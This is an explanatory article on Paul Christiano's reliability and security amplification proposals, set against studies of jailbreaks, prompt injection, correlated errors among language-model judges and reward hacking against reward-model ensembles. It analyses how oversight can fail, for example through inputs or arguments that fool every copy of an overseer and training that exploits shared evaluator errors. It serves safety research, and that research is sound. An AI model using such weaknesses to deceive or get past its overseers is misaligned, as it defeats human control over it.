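# Security and reliability amplification compared with the adversarial fragility of language models

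## What amplification is and what it was meant to protect against

In AI safety research, amplification means combining many calls to an AI model into a larger, slower system that does better work than a single call. The researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea between 2016 and 2018 as part of a plan for training AI systems on tasks too large for any person to perform or judge. The plan builds each new system from copies of the previous one, so a flaw in the copies can spread through the whole system. Christiano therefore proposed reliability amplification to protect against failures that happen by chance, and security amplification to protect against inputs that make a model fail every time.

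Both proposals predate today's chat assistants and coding agents built on language models. Researchers now have long experience with harmful inputs to these systems. Users find wordings that get forbidden answers out of a model, and web pages contain hidden instructions that hijack the agents reading them.

### The loop of amplification and distillation

A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. The rules of a board game provide one, and people can provide one for labelling photographs by doing the task themselves. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a signal for work such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge the result.

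OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for general readers, uses a computer network as its worked example. Someone asks an AI assistant how to defend a collection of servers and routers. An overseer, meaning the person or model whose judgement trains or checks the system, splits up the question. One copy of the assistant considers attacks on the servers, another considers attacks on the routers, and a third uses their answers to work out how the attacks might interact. The overseer then combines the results into a single reply. This process, called the amplification step, should produce a better reply than the assistant would write alone, but it requires three copies of the assistant as well as the overseer.

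Distillation brings the computation needed back down. Engineers collect many questions with the replies that the overseer and the copies produced, and train a new model to give such replies directly, without splitting the question. The new model then replaces the old assistant, and the overseer can hand larger pieces of work to copies of it. The process starts from OpenAI's assumption that a person can identify the parts of a task and can do very small tasks unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

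Write H for the human, X for the current model and Amplify(H, X) for the team of H with several copies of X. One round is then

X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X)).

X answers at random at first, so it begins by learning the questions that H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to manage slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. According to Christiano and colleagues, if everything goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. With three subquestions per question, ten rounds correspond to a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, small questions at the bottom. Training never runs the whole tree, because each round splits a question only once and uses what X has already learnt to answer the subquestions.

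Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to find better ones, and training then teaches the network to suggest those better moves directly. The comparison is close, but amplification has no score from outside the loop, which matters for safety. A Go program that has learnt something false tends to lose games, and training on those losses helps correct it. In amplification, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the overseer splits questions and combines the replies, and a mistake that enters the training data in one round can become the standard for the next.

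The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can run stably under easy conditions. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm split up the questions in place of a human. The models learnt almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also included no attacker, so they didn't test the loop's security.

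### Why the loop needs protection

Christiano's standard for good behaviour in these systems is corrigibility, which means cooperating honestly with the people in charge, including by letting them notice and correct mistakes. According to Cotra, the loop's safety depends on both of its steps. The way the overseer combines well-behaved agents must not lead the team to pursue harmful aims, and a model that imitates the team must not pick up such aims in training.

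Combining agents can make failure more likely. Suppose that each call to the assistant has a 1 percent chance of a bad failure, that failures are independent, and that one bad answer ruins the whole reply. A team that makes ten calls then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If distillation copies the team faithfully, the next round makes ten calls to a model that already fails 10 percent of the time, and the failure rate rises to about 63 percent. After a third round, failure is almost certain. These figures assume that the overseer catches no bad answers, though a sensible one would catch some. Christiano worried that even a tiny initial failure rate could grow towards 1 in this way if nothing in the loop reduced it.

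In distillation, a model that learns to imitate a person also learns the person's weak spots. If some trick, threat or confusing screen layout would get the human overseer to approve something terrible, it will probably work on a competent imitator too. Even without a malicious outsider, a training process that searches hard for highly rated outputs may find ones that get their ratings by exploiting the overseer. For this reason, Christiano used "attack" broadly, for any input that makes an agent stop behaving as intended, whoever or whatever produced it.

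The scheme involves more than imitation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), written by the LessWrong contributor zhukeepa and endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable account of his views, calls the imitation-only picture a common misconception. In the fuller version, the amplified overseer also rewards the new model for good work, audits its reasoning at random and punishes it heavily for anything subversive. Red teams, groups whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, search for situations in which the model fails. All this makes the scheme depend more on the overseer, since an audit is of little use if the auditor is unreliable or easy to fool.

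### Chance failures and bad inputs

To separate the two kinds of failure, Christiano imagined a group made up of copies of himself. Suppose that on one day in a million, a copy feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction. A large group is very unlikely to have two such copies at once, so the others have a good chance of containing the damage. But if a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the group's work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

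Redundancy greatly reduces the risk from random failures, but it doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. Let p(x) be the probability that a single copy fails on input x, and suppose that the copies fail independently once the input is fixed. The probability that all n copies fail is then p(x)ⁿ. With p(x) = 0.01 and ten copies, this is one in 10²⁰, but with p(x) = 1 it stays at 1 however many copies there are.

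Language models often fall between the extremes. They usually generate text partly at random, so the same harmful input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work or, in some studies, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a set number of attempts works. These two measures can differ greatly. An input that succeeds 2 percent of the time has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A low failure rate is therefore little reassurance when an attacker can retry freely, and chance failures become a security problem too.

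Reliability amplification combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a slower agent that is much less likely to fail by chance. Christiano suggested having the copies discuss a decision and then vote on one another's proposals.

Security amplification takes an agent that has some bad inputs and combines copies of it into a group for which bad inputs are much harder to find. Christiano's candidate method was meta-execution, in which each copy handles only small messages and pointers to other messages, so no copy reads the whole input.

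He measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by how many exist, reasoning that an input nobody can find does no harm in practice. He thought repeated rounds of amplification might remove weaknesses that came from the human overseer, but not those that the learning process itself introduced, which would need other solutions.

### The texts and their dates

Christiano published the proposal for reliability amplification on 20 October 2016 and the one for security amplification on 26 October. A later post discussed universality, the question of whether enough copies of a very restricted overseer could together become arbitrarily capable. It also tied the case for security amplification to the complexity of the inputs each copy sees. That post existed by 1 July 2018, when *Paul's research agenda FAQ* referred readers to it.

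The 2016 posts reached a wider audience through the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research. LessWrong's topic page *Iterated Amplification* dates the republished versions to 31 January 2019 for reliability and 6 February 2019 for security. Christiano's series *Iterated Amplification* (2018) placed both under the heading "Possible approaches", some way after the posts that describe the loop itself. Its preface described the overall approach as a research programme rather than a worked-out solution. Christiano's view had not changed much some years later, when he answered the forum question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* He still thought the loop was a plausible way to train very capable systems, but nobody had worked out the details, and he now saw limits on how capable the resulting models could become.

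### Terms from the study of attacks

Much of the vocabulary in research on attacks comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels it after someone changes a few pixel values.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or filters should prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker who has found one does not need a new jailbreak for each question.

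In prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. An attacker puts harmful instructions in material the model reads while doing its job, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. An assistant that can send messages or run code may then do so for the attacker.

In adversarial training, developers find inputs on which a model fails and train it to respond to them properly. They hope this will also protect against attacks they did not find. Red teams played a similar role in Christiano's wider plan.

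An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the specific defence under test. A defence may stop every attack in an old collection because none of them was designed against it, then fail once someone studies how it works.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison (2024), said that the image recognition field had written over 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and made very limited progress. He told those working on language models that their problem was harder and that they might have less time to solve it.

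It is less clear whether that record counts against amplification. Most published attacks target a single model that answers a user or carries out a task, while Christiano was concerned with a group of agents overseeing the training of another system. Still, there are reasons to expect some of the same weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers what happens when the model that helps with training is open to attack. It rates several approaches by the ability and incentive of the system in training to exploit that model. Imitation-based amplification is rated high for ability, low for incentive and medium for overall risk. The incentive is presumably low because a model rewarded for copying gains little from fooling whoever it copies. FAR.AI calls the ratings subjective, and they are no substitute for a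 test. But researchers can examine parts of Christiano's hope separately, such as whether copies fail independently, whether small inputs are safe, and whether splitting a task keeps an attack from getting through.

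## Voting among copies to remove chance failures

The standard engineering remedy for a machine that occasionally makes mistakes is to run the calculation three times and keep the answer that at least two runs produce. Reliability amplification applies this method to agents that give advice or take actions. Christiano thought this was possible but considerably more delicate, because such agents often have many acceptable answers to choose from and may have to follow a plan over many steps.

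### The approval vote

Christiano's scheme draws three agents at random to make a single decision. The agents talk, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent can endorse any number of the proposals. The group carries out the proposal with the most endorsements, with ties broken at random.

He stated the goal in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in response to what it sees, and a benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people in charge, whatever the input. Drawing an agent means drawing a policy from some distribution A. Christiano calls A ε-close to a benign policy if there is a distribution B, made up only of benign policies, whose total variation distance from A is at most ε. In symbols,

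|A(E) − B(E)| ≤ ε for every event E.

In the simplest case, a draw from A gives a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The task is to use any number of copies of A to build, within a fixed time such as a day, a new agent that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar ability, with δ much smaller than ε.

Under this definition, chance failures depend on which agent is drawn, not on which question it receives. Separate draws therefore fail independently, as voting requires. Christiano left security amplification to handle failures caused by the input.

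Suppose the scheme draws three agents, each independently an adversary with probability ε. If two or more are adversaries, the group fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε², which is tiny when ε is small. Exactly one is an adversary with probability of about 3ε, and the vote then decides the outcome. If the group chose at random among the three proposals, it would pick the adversary's a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about 3ε × 1/3 = ε, so three agents would be no safer than one. To do better, the two sound agents must recognise each other, or good proposals, more often than chance.

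Christiano argued that even a modest advantage would be enough, because the procedure can be repeated. Repeating it could take a lot of computation, though. If a lone adversary prevails 30 percent of the time instead of 33, each round of voting multiplies the failure rate by about 0.9, and cutting it tenfold takes 22 rounds. Each round triples the number of agents, so the full group would have more than 31 billion members unless distillation reduced the computation needed to run the intermediate groups.

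### What voting gains in the best case

The best case is one in which two sound agents always prevail. If each agent fails 1 percent of the time, a majority of three fails with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 percent. The team of ten described earlier, which a single failure ruins, fails 9.6 percent of the time without voting.

Where the votes take place also matters. Thirty agents could form three teams of ten, with each team doing the whole task before the teams vote on the result. This group fails about 2.6 percent of the time. If the same agents instead work in threes and vote on each of the ten parts, they fail about 0.3 percent of the time, because the votes remove errors before they can affect the rest of the task.

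This protection matters most when the new model learns by imitation. Under reinforcement learning, the overseer scores the model's behaviour. An overseer who fails 1 percent of the time shifts the average score by only about 0.01, so a model trained on that score should still avoid very bad actions. Christiano regarded this as a form of reliability amplification already built into the training. It works only if training is precise enough to turn small differences in score into reliable behaviour.

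### Why it is harder than repeating a calculation

Sound agents may give different and equally good pieces of advice, whereas correct runs of a calculation all give the same number. In Christiano's example, each agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't agree on which to adopt, there may be no way to single out the bad answer, and no amount of voting brings the failure rate below 1 percent. The agents discuss their answers before the vote to reach that agreement.

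A sequence of decisions adds another difficulty. Three sound agents may each propose the first move of a different good plan. Once the group chooses a move, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue, so the other two can't take over if that agent later fails. Christiano therefore needed the agents to build a shared version of whatever private notes or intentions guide the work, so that any of them could carry on. He would also have accepted a weaker arrangement in which each pair of agents can build this shared version and the third can arbitrate if one of the pair fails.

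The agents also need roughly equal abilities. Two ordinary people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence are unlikely to control the outcome, even with two votes out of three. Even if its own proposal loses, a cleverer adversary can influence the vote in favor of whichever honest proposal contains a flaw that the other two can't see.

Finally, deliberation leaves agents less time for the problem itself. Repeating a calculation three times triples the total computation but makes no single run harder, whereas agents that deliberate must also argue about proposals and criticise one another's choices. The group may therefore be more reliable but less capable than one agent working alone. Christiano didn't know whether the loop could make up for this.

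### When the exchange pays

The loop needs a net gain from two steps that pull in opposite directions. Let a round of voting divide the failure rate by R and reduce capability by Δ. Let a round of capability amplification, in which agents split up a task and combine their answers, increase capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′. Christiano's condition for making progress on both is

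Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Reliability is measured on a logarithmic scale because failure rates multiply. Suppose the loop runs a rounds of capability amplification and b rounds of voting. Capability rises if aΔ′ > bΔ, and reliability rises if b log R > a log R′. Some ratio of b to a satisfies both inequalities exactly when Christiano's condition holds.

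With the figures above, splitting a task among ten agents raises the failure rate from 1 to 9.6 percent, so R′ is 9.6. Voting reduces the rate from 1 to 0.03 percent, so R is about 34. The loop would therefore still gain capability overall if a round of voting reduced capability by up to about one and a half times as much as a round of splitting adds.

In the best case, R grows as the failure rate falls, because a majority vote of three reduces a failure rate of ε to roughly 3ε². If the initial rate is small enough, voting then recovers far more reliability than splitting loses. Christiano expected a smaller benefit, in which voting divides the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. He called the condition quite plausible but not certain.

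### How shared failures set a floor

If each copy independently fails on a given input with probability p, a majority of three fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is smaller than p when p is below one half and larger when p is above it. On an input where each copy fails 90 percent of the time, the majority fails 97 percent of the time, and adding more copies raises that rate further.

Failures that affect every copy limit how much voting can help, even when the overall failure rate is low. Suppose each copy fails 1 percent of the time, and a fifth of those failures come from causes that affect every copy. A majority of three then fails about 0.22 percent of the time, roughly seven times as often as with three independent copies. Adding more copies can remove the remaining 0.02 percentage points, but it can't lower the rate below 0.2 percent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration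 with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of this kind for nine voters. A hidden variable S marks a shared failure. Given S, the voters err independently, at one rate when S is 0 and another when S is 1.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that leave every voter better than chance don't change this limit, but the majority needs more voters to get close to it.

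If copies share a fifth of their failures, R in Christiano's condition falls from about 34 to 4.6 for the first round of voting. The capability that the round may lose then falls from at most one and a half times what splitting gains to at most about two thirds of it. A second round removes almost no further failures, so its R is close to 1, while each round of splitting still multiplies the failures that remain. Whether voting can support the loop therefore depends largely on how often copies fail for the same reason, which experiments with language models can measure for ordinary mistakes.

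### A million steps without an error

The most striking success so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the whole sequence correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. At the time, leading models given the whole puzzle at once could rarely solve it with more than five or six disks.

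Their system, called MAKER, makes a separate set of calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move with the resulting position. The system discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these often result from faulty reasoning. It keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other, and passes the winning position to the next set of calls.

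If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a margin of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising the chance that a single step is correct to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. At an error rate of one in a thousand per call, a single vote per step makes a perfect run of the 20-disk puzzle practically impossible. A margin of two votes gives about a 35 percent chance, and a margin of three gives 99.9 percent. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't require very large votes.

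This formula relies on errors being independent, which Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong in both. But in the full run, when they counted the long replies and repaired the badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. One step took 18 votes to settle, for no obvious reason. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors and may have been essential to the result.

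The puzzle also avoids most of the difficulties that Christiano raised. Every step has exactly one correct move, so the votes can be compared exactly. The position on the pegs contains everything the next call needs, and no call relies on a plan hidden from the others. People supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to reduce this reliance on people in a small experiment on multiplication, where agents proposed ways of splitting a problem and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and 95 percent of the six-digit pairs.

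The result depends heavily on easy steps, as another puzzle shows. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping, and again gave the models the winning strategy. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred in at most 8 percent of attempts at any step. Most steps in Checkers Jumping were just as easy, but from n = 12 a few had error rates above 50 percent, and extra votes only confirmed the same wrong move. The method stopped working beyond n = 11, which takes only 143 moves.

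Pushkin and Abbé recovered some of these steps by asking the model to predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, then pooling the predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini reached n = 13. The method gives each call more context, which partly reverses the splitting. They also found that different models mostly got stuck on different steps, which suggests that a mixed group might do better than copies of one model.

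### Voting on whether an answer is acceptable

Christiano's agents approve or reject proposals, so their answers don't have to match. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a similar method in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes a reply, and several copies of a checker independently accept or reject it. If too few accept, the writer writes another. Unlike Christiano's agents, the writer and the checkers don't discuss anything.

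The experiments used six checkers and required four approvals. In the first task, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini's final answer was wrong 62 percent of the time, and checking reduced this to 15.6 percent. In the second task, a customer service bot had to protect a password from one particular attack prompt, and checking reduced leaks from 22 percent to 3.2 percent.

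A simple majority would not have given the mathematics result, because when individual answers are wrong 62 percent of the time, the majority is wrong even more often. The vote helped because checkers approved 73 percent of good answers and only 21 percent of bad ones. Using checkers can work when there are many acceptable answers and a few common ways to fail, conditions under which counting identical answers doesn't work.

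Voting has its own floor, though, because it can reduce failures without limit only if some good answer wins more approvals than every bad one. A bad answer that checkers find unusually convincing makes up a growing share of what gets through. On the mathematics task, each tenfold cut in failures cost an estimated 3.8 times as much as an unchecked reply if all bad answers were treated alike, and 9.9 times as much after allowing for differences between them. The experiment used one prompt per task and models that were already old, and Watts and Sokol describe it as a proof of concept.

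### Copies of one model

Amplification mainly uses copies of the same model, and on many tasks these copies make nearly the same mistakes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote and ran each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the errors for the worst-represented groups.

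The same thing happens when models act as judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) assembled juries from copies of one model and asked them to compare pairs of replies. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between copies' errors was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. One small Qwen3 model scored 46.3 percent alone, 47.5 percent as a jury of three and 48.2 percent as a jury of five.

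Voting can lower accuracy on difficult questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with the majority answer over 64 samples on graduate-level science problems. Voting reduced expected accuracy on most of the hard ones. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each word usefully predicted which problems these were.

These results are consistent with the million-step run. When a model can do a task but occasionally slips, its errors fall in different places across repeated samples, whereas errors from a settled misconception recur. Most of these experiments measured ordinary mistakes, but Christiano mainly worried about an agent that stops cooperating with the people in charge. How often copies of a model would do that together has to be measured separately.

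### Different models, similar mistakes

A natural response is to mix models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. The paper found related patterns when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

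Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models often agree because both are usually right. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

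Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy, so a model overseeing others in this way is most lenient towards the errors it shares.

Later studies put a number on how much such panels are worth. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined error rate varies about as much as that of

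n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. However large the panel, this can't exceed 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models choosing the better of two replies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to models deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Panel | Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
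|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | Hossain and colleagues | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models together | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |

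Three independent judges with 92 percent accuracy would produce a wrong majority about 1.8 percent of the time, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was wrong 6.7 percent of the time. Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but it conflicts with Christiano's requirement that the agents have similar abilities. It was also less accurate than using the three strongest judges on their own.

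In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of nine judges barely beat the best single judge, which scored 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. That can't explain the whole pattern, because Hossain and colleagues also found strong dependence between errors in a different task.

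Panels with the same average correlation can differ in β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can't pick a correct answer that no member has given, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted about 2 percent. The measured figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. It also isn't a strict limit on Christiano's scheme, in which agents talk before they propose anything and might reach an answer that none would have found alone.

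Voting may not select the right answer even when some member of the group gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that failed on the same question usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote the models that were right (the sound agents, in Christiano's terms).

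### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers met the same limit earlier when trying to make training signals more reliable. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score a language model's outputs, and developers then train the language model to score highly. Training can exploit a reward model's errors just as it can an overseer's, which researchers call reward hacking. Combining the scores of several reward models is an obvious defence, because the rest may not overrate an output that one does. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that this helps.

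Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both to train language models and to choose among finished outputs. Ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained language models worked better than ensembles whose members shared a starting point and differed only in later training. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of output. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly describes disagreement within an ensemble as only a weak guide to when the ensemble is wrong, partly because its members come from the same underlying model.

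Training can also make rare shared errors common. A random sample of outputs may contain very few that every reward model overrates, but a language model trained to get high scores from the ensemble will tend to produce more of them. The 0.2 percent floor in the earlier example assumes that nothing is searching for inputs on which all the copies fail.

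## Splitting an input so that no overseer sees all of it

When an input makes every copy of an agent fail, adding more copies to a vote doesn't help. Christiano designed meta-execution to split such an input so that no copy sees all of it. The copies that handle the pieces also choose how to describe them to one another, so an attacker doesn't control the wording of most of the messages they read.

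### Messages, pointers and agents

A message consists of a short text and pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent can pass on a pointer without looking at what it points to. With pointers in square brackets, a message might read "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". Since [purple] can point to another message of the same kind, a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size.

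Every computation begins with the same question: "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The state is the system's memory, and the input is whatever has just arrived from a user or the outside world. A new agent sees only this question. It can open a pointer such as [red], create another agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked.

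Christiano called this roundabout start a level of indirection. If the process began with the user's question instead, the user would choose the words that the first agent reads. Donovan asks in *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?* whether the indirection mainly provides security and the splitting mainly provides capability. That can be only partly right, because security also depends on the splitting. Hiding the user's wording achieves little if some agent has to open the whole input to answer.

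Neither messages nor agents ever change. If an agent is asked to sort the list that [purple] points to, it returns a pointer to a new, sorted list, and [purple] still points to the old one. When agent A answers a question, the system keeps A as it was and creates a new agent, A′, that remembers the exchange. Christiano chose this design because agents that alter shared data need conventions about who may change what, whereas these agents only need to know what makes a reply accurate and helpful. But because A′ remembers the exchange, a sender who kept questioning the latest version of one agent could show it the whole input bit by bit, so the agents must know to divide the work among different agents.

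A budget keeps the computation finite. The first agent might receive 10⁹ operations, and it uses one each time it opens a pointer or sends a message. It also gives part of its budget to the recipient of each message, which may return what it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to say it needs a larger budget.

The final reply may contain pointers, so the system has to turn it into ordinary text by asking agents narrower and narrower questions. It asks for the first character, the string that remains after it, and the character's numerical code, then whether that number is zero and whether it is even. The system can identify the letter n, whose code is 110, from seven answers about evenness if it halves the number, rounding down, after each one. The narrowest questions allow only yes or no, and the system repeats any that gets a different reply.

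### A sentence that no agent reads whole

Suppose the input is "Anna is not playing solitaire", and the system has to say whether, according to the sentence, Anna is playing the game it mentions. The work could go as follows.

1. An agent finds the gaps between words by asking, of one character at a time, whether it is a space. Five new agents then open one word each.
2. Another agent asks those five what kind of word they hold. It learns that [1] is a name, [3] reverses the meaning of a claim, [4] is an activity and [5] is a game. It doesn't ask what the words are.
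3. That agent writes the message "the claim [p] is false". Here [p] leads to "person [1] is doing [q]", and [q] leads to "activity [4] with game [5]".
4. The agent responsible for the answer opens only the top message. It asks another agent whether [p] describes the person taking part in the game, and the reply is yes. Since the top message calls that claim false, the answer is no.

No agent saw more than one of the original words, and the agent that gave the answer saw none. As a result, the agents had to spell out grammar that a reader applies without thinking.

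In this scheme, what an agent reads depends on the original input and on how other agents choose to represent it. Those agents try not to write anything they would mishandle themselves. Christiano hoped that this caution would make an attacker's task harder. He applied the idea to three hypothetical weaknesses, but warned that he couldn't argue convincingly that it would fix any of them.

### The magic phrase

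In the first case, an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano made the problem harder by supposing that just thinking of the phrase also causes failure. An agent that had read "not playing so" might fail while guessing how the sentence ends. The agents aren't allowed to get around this by finding and avoiding the phrase, because the method is supposed to protect a weak agent from attackers who are cleverer than it is.

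As in the example above, no agent has to read the phrase. An agent might still write it when describing something to another agent, so the agents vary their wording at random. Instead of just sending the phrase, an attacker now has to create a situation in which some agent will probably write it despite this variation.

Rare accidents would remain. If each message has a one in a million chance of containing the phrase, a computation with a million messages has a 63 percent chance of containing it at least once. Voting can deal with these accidents because copies that choose their words at random fail in different places. If three copies perform each step and two sound copies always outvote a faulty one, the chance that at least one step in the computation fails drops to about three in a million.

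All this depends on the phrase being unusual. Rewording can't protect an agent that fails on a phrase as common as "one more", and Christiano was willing to reject such an agent as too insecure to start from. The problem is more serious if the trigger is an idea instead of a particular wording, because an idea survives paraphrase and agents can't work on a subject for long without representing it to one another.

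Taking a long message apart word by word would also require a lot of work. Christiano planned to spread that work over several rounds of training, in which agents would first learn to handle a text sentence by sentence and then to handle each sentence word by word.

### The unreasonably compelling argument

Some arguments might persuade an agent of almost anything without giving it good reasons. Christiano expected a careful agent's beliefs to become more accurate when it read people's arguments, but he was less confident about arguments from more powerful intelligences. Hiding individual words does not help, because someone eventually has to decide whether the argument is sound.

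Splitting would turn that decision into questions such as "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" The agents would need a way to answer without just opening all three pointers and consulting their intuition. Christiano believed that people can find procedures at least slightly more abstract than this, and more accurate than intuition alone, but he thought the question was largely empirical.

If such procedures exist, an agent can review the record of how the group reached its conclusion. By Christiano's standard, an evaluation has gone wrong if someone who fully understood the process wouldn't think it should have persuaded them. A bad argument could still pass the review. A single step might contain something misleading, in which case the agents can split that step further, or the reviewer might be misled about the sequence as a whole.

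The possibility of a misled reviewer leads to what Christiano called a fixed point. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces an agent, convinces it again when it reads an abstract account of how it was convinced, and does the same with an account of that review, and so on at every level. No amount of splitting would stop it. If finding such an argument takes effort F, and dₙ is the least effort needed to find any attack after n rounds of security amplification, then

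dₙ ≤ F for every n.

Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack, but a fixed point would end that growth at F.

Christiano wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny would really be an attack. He found it very hard to construct a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and such an argument seems to convince for reasons the agent endorses. This is the least persuasive part of his case. The attacker he had in mind was more intelligent than any human, so his difficulty in finding an example is weak evidence. The same kind of agent also performs every review, and copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, so approval at ten levels may be only slightly stronger evidence than approval at one. Christiano thought it much more likely that the agents would fail to assess arguments in pieces and would have to go back to reading them whole.

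### The appeal to a broken intuition

People can often answer a question immediately but can't explain how they did it. Most of these intuitions may be sound while a few are badly wrong. Christiano gives the example of a thought experiment about simulations and torture that upsets someone and makes them answer irrationally. An attacker could arrange a problem so that the whole result depends on an answer like that.

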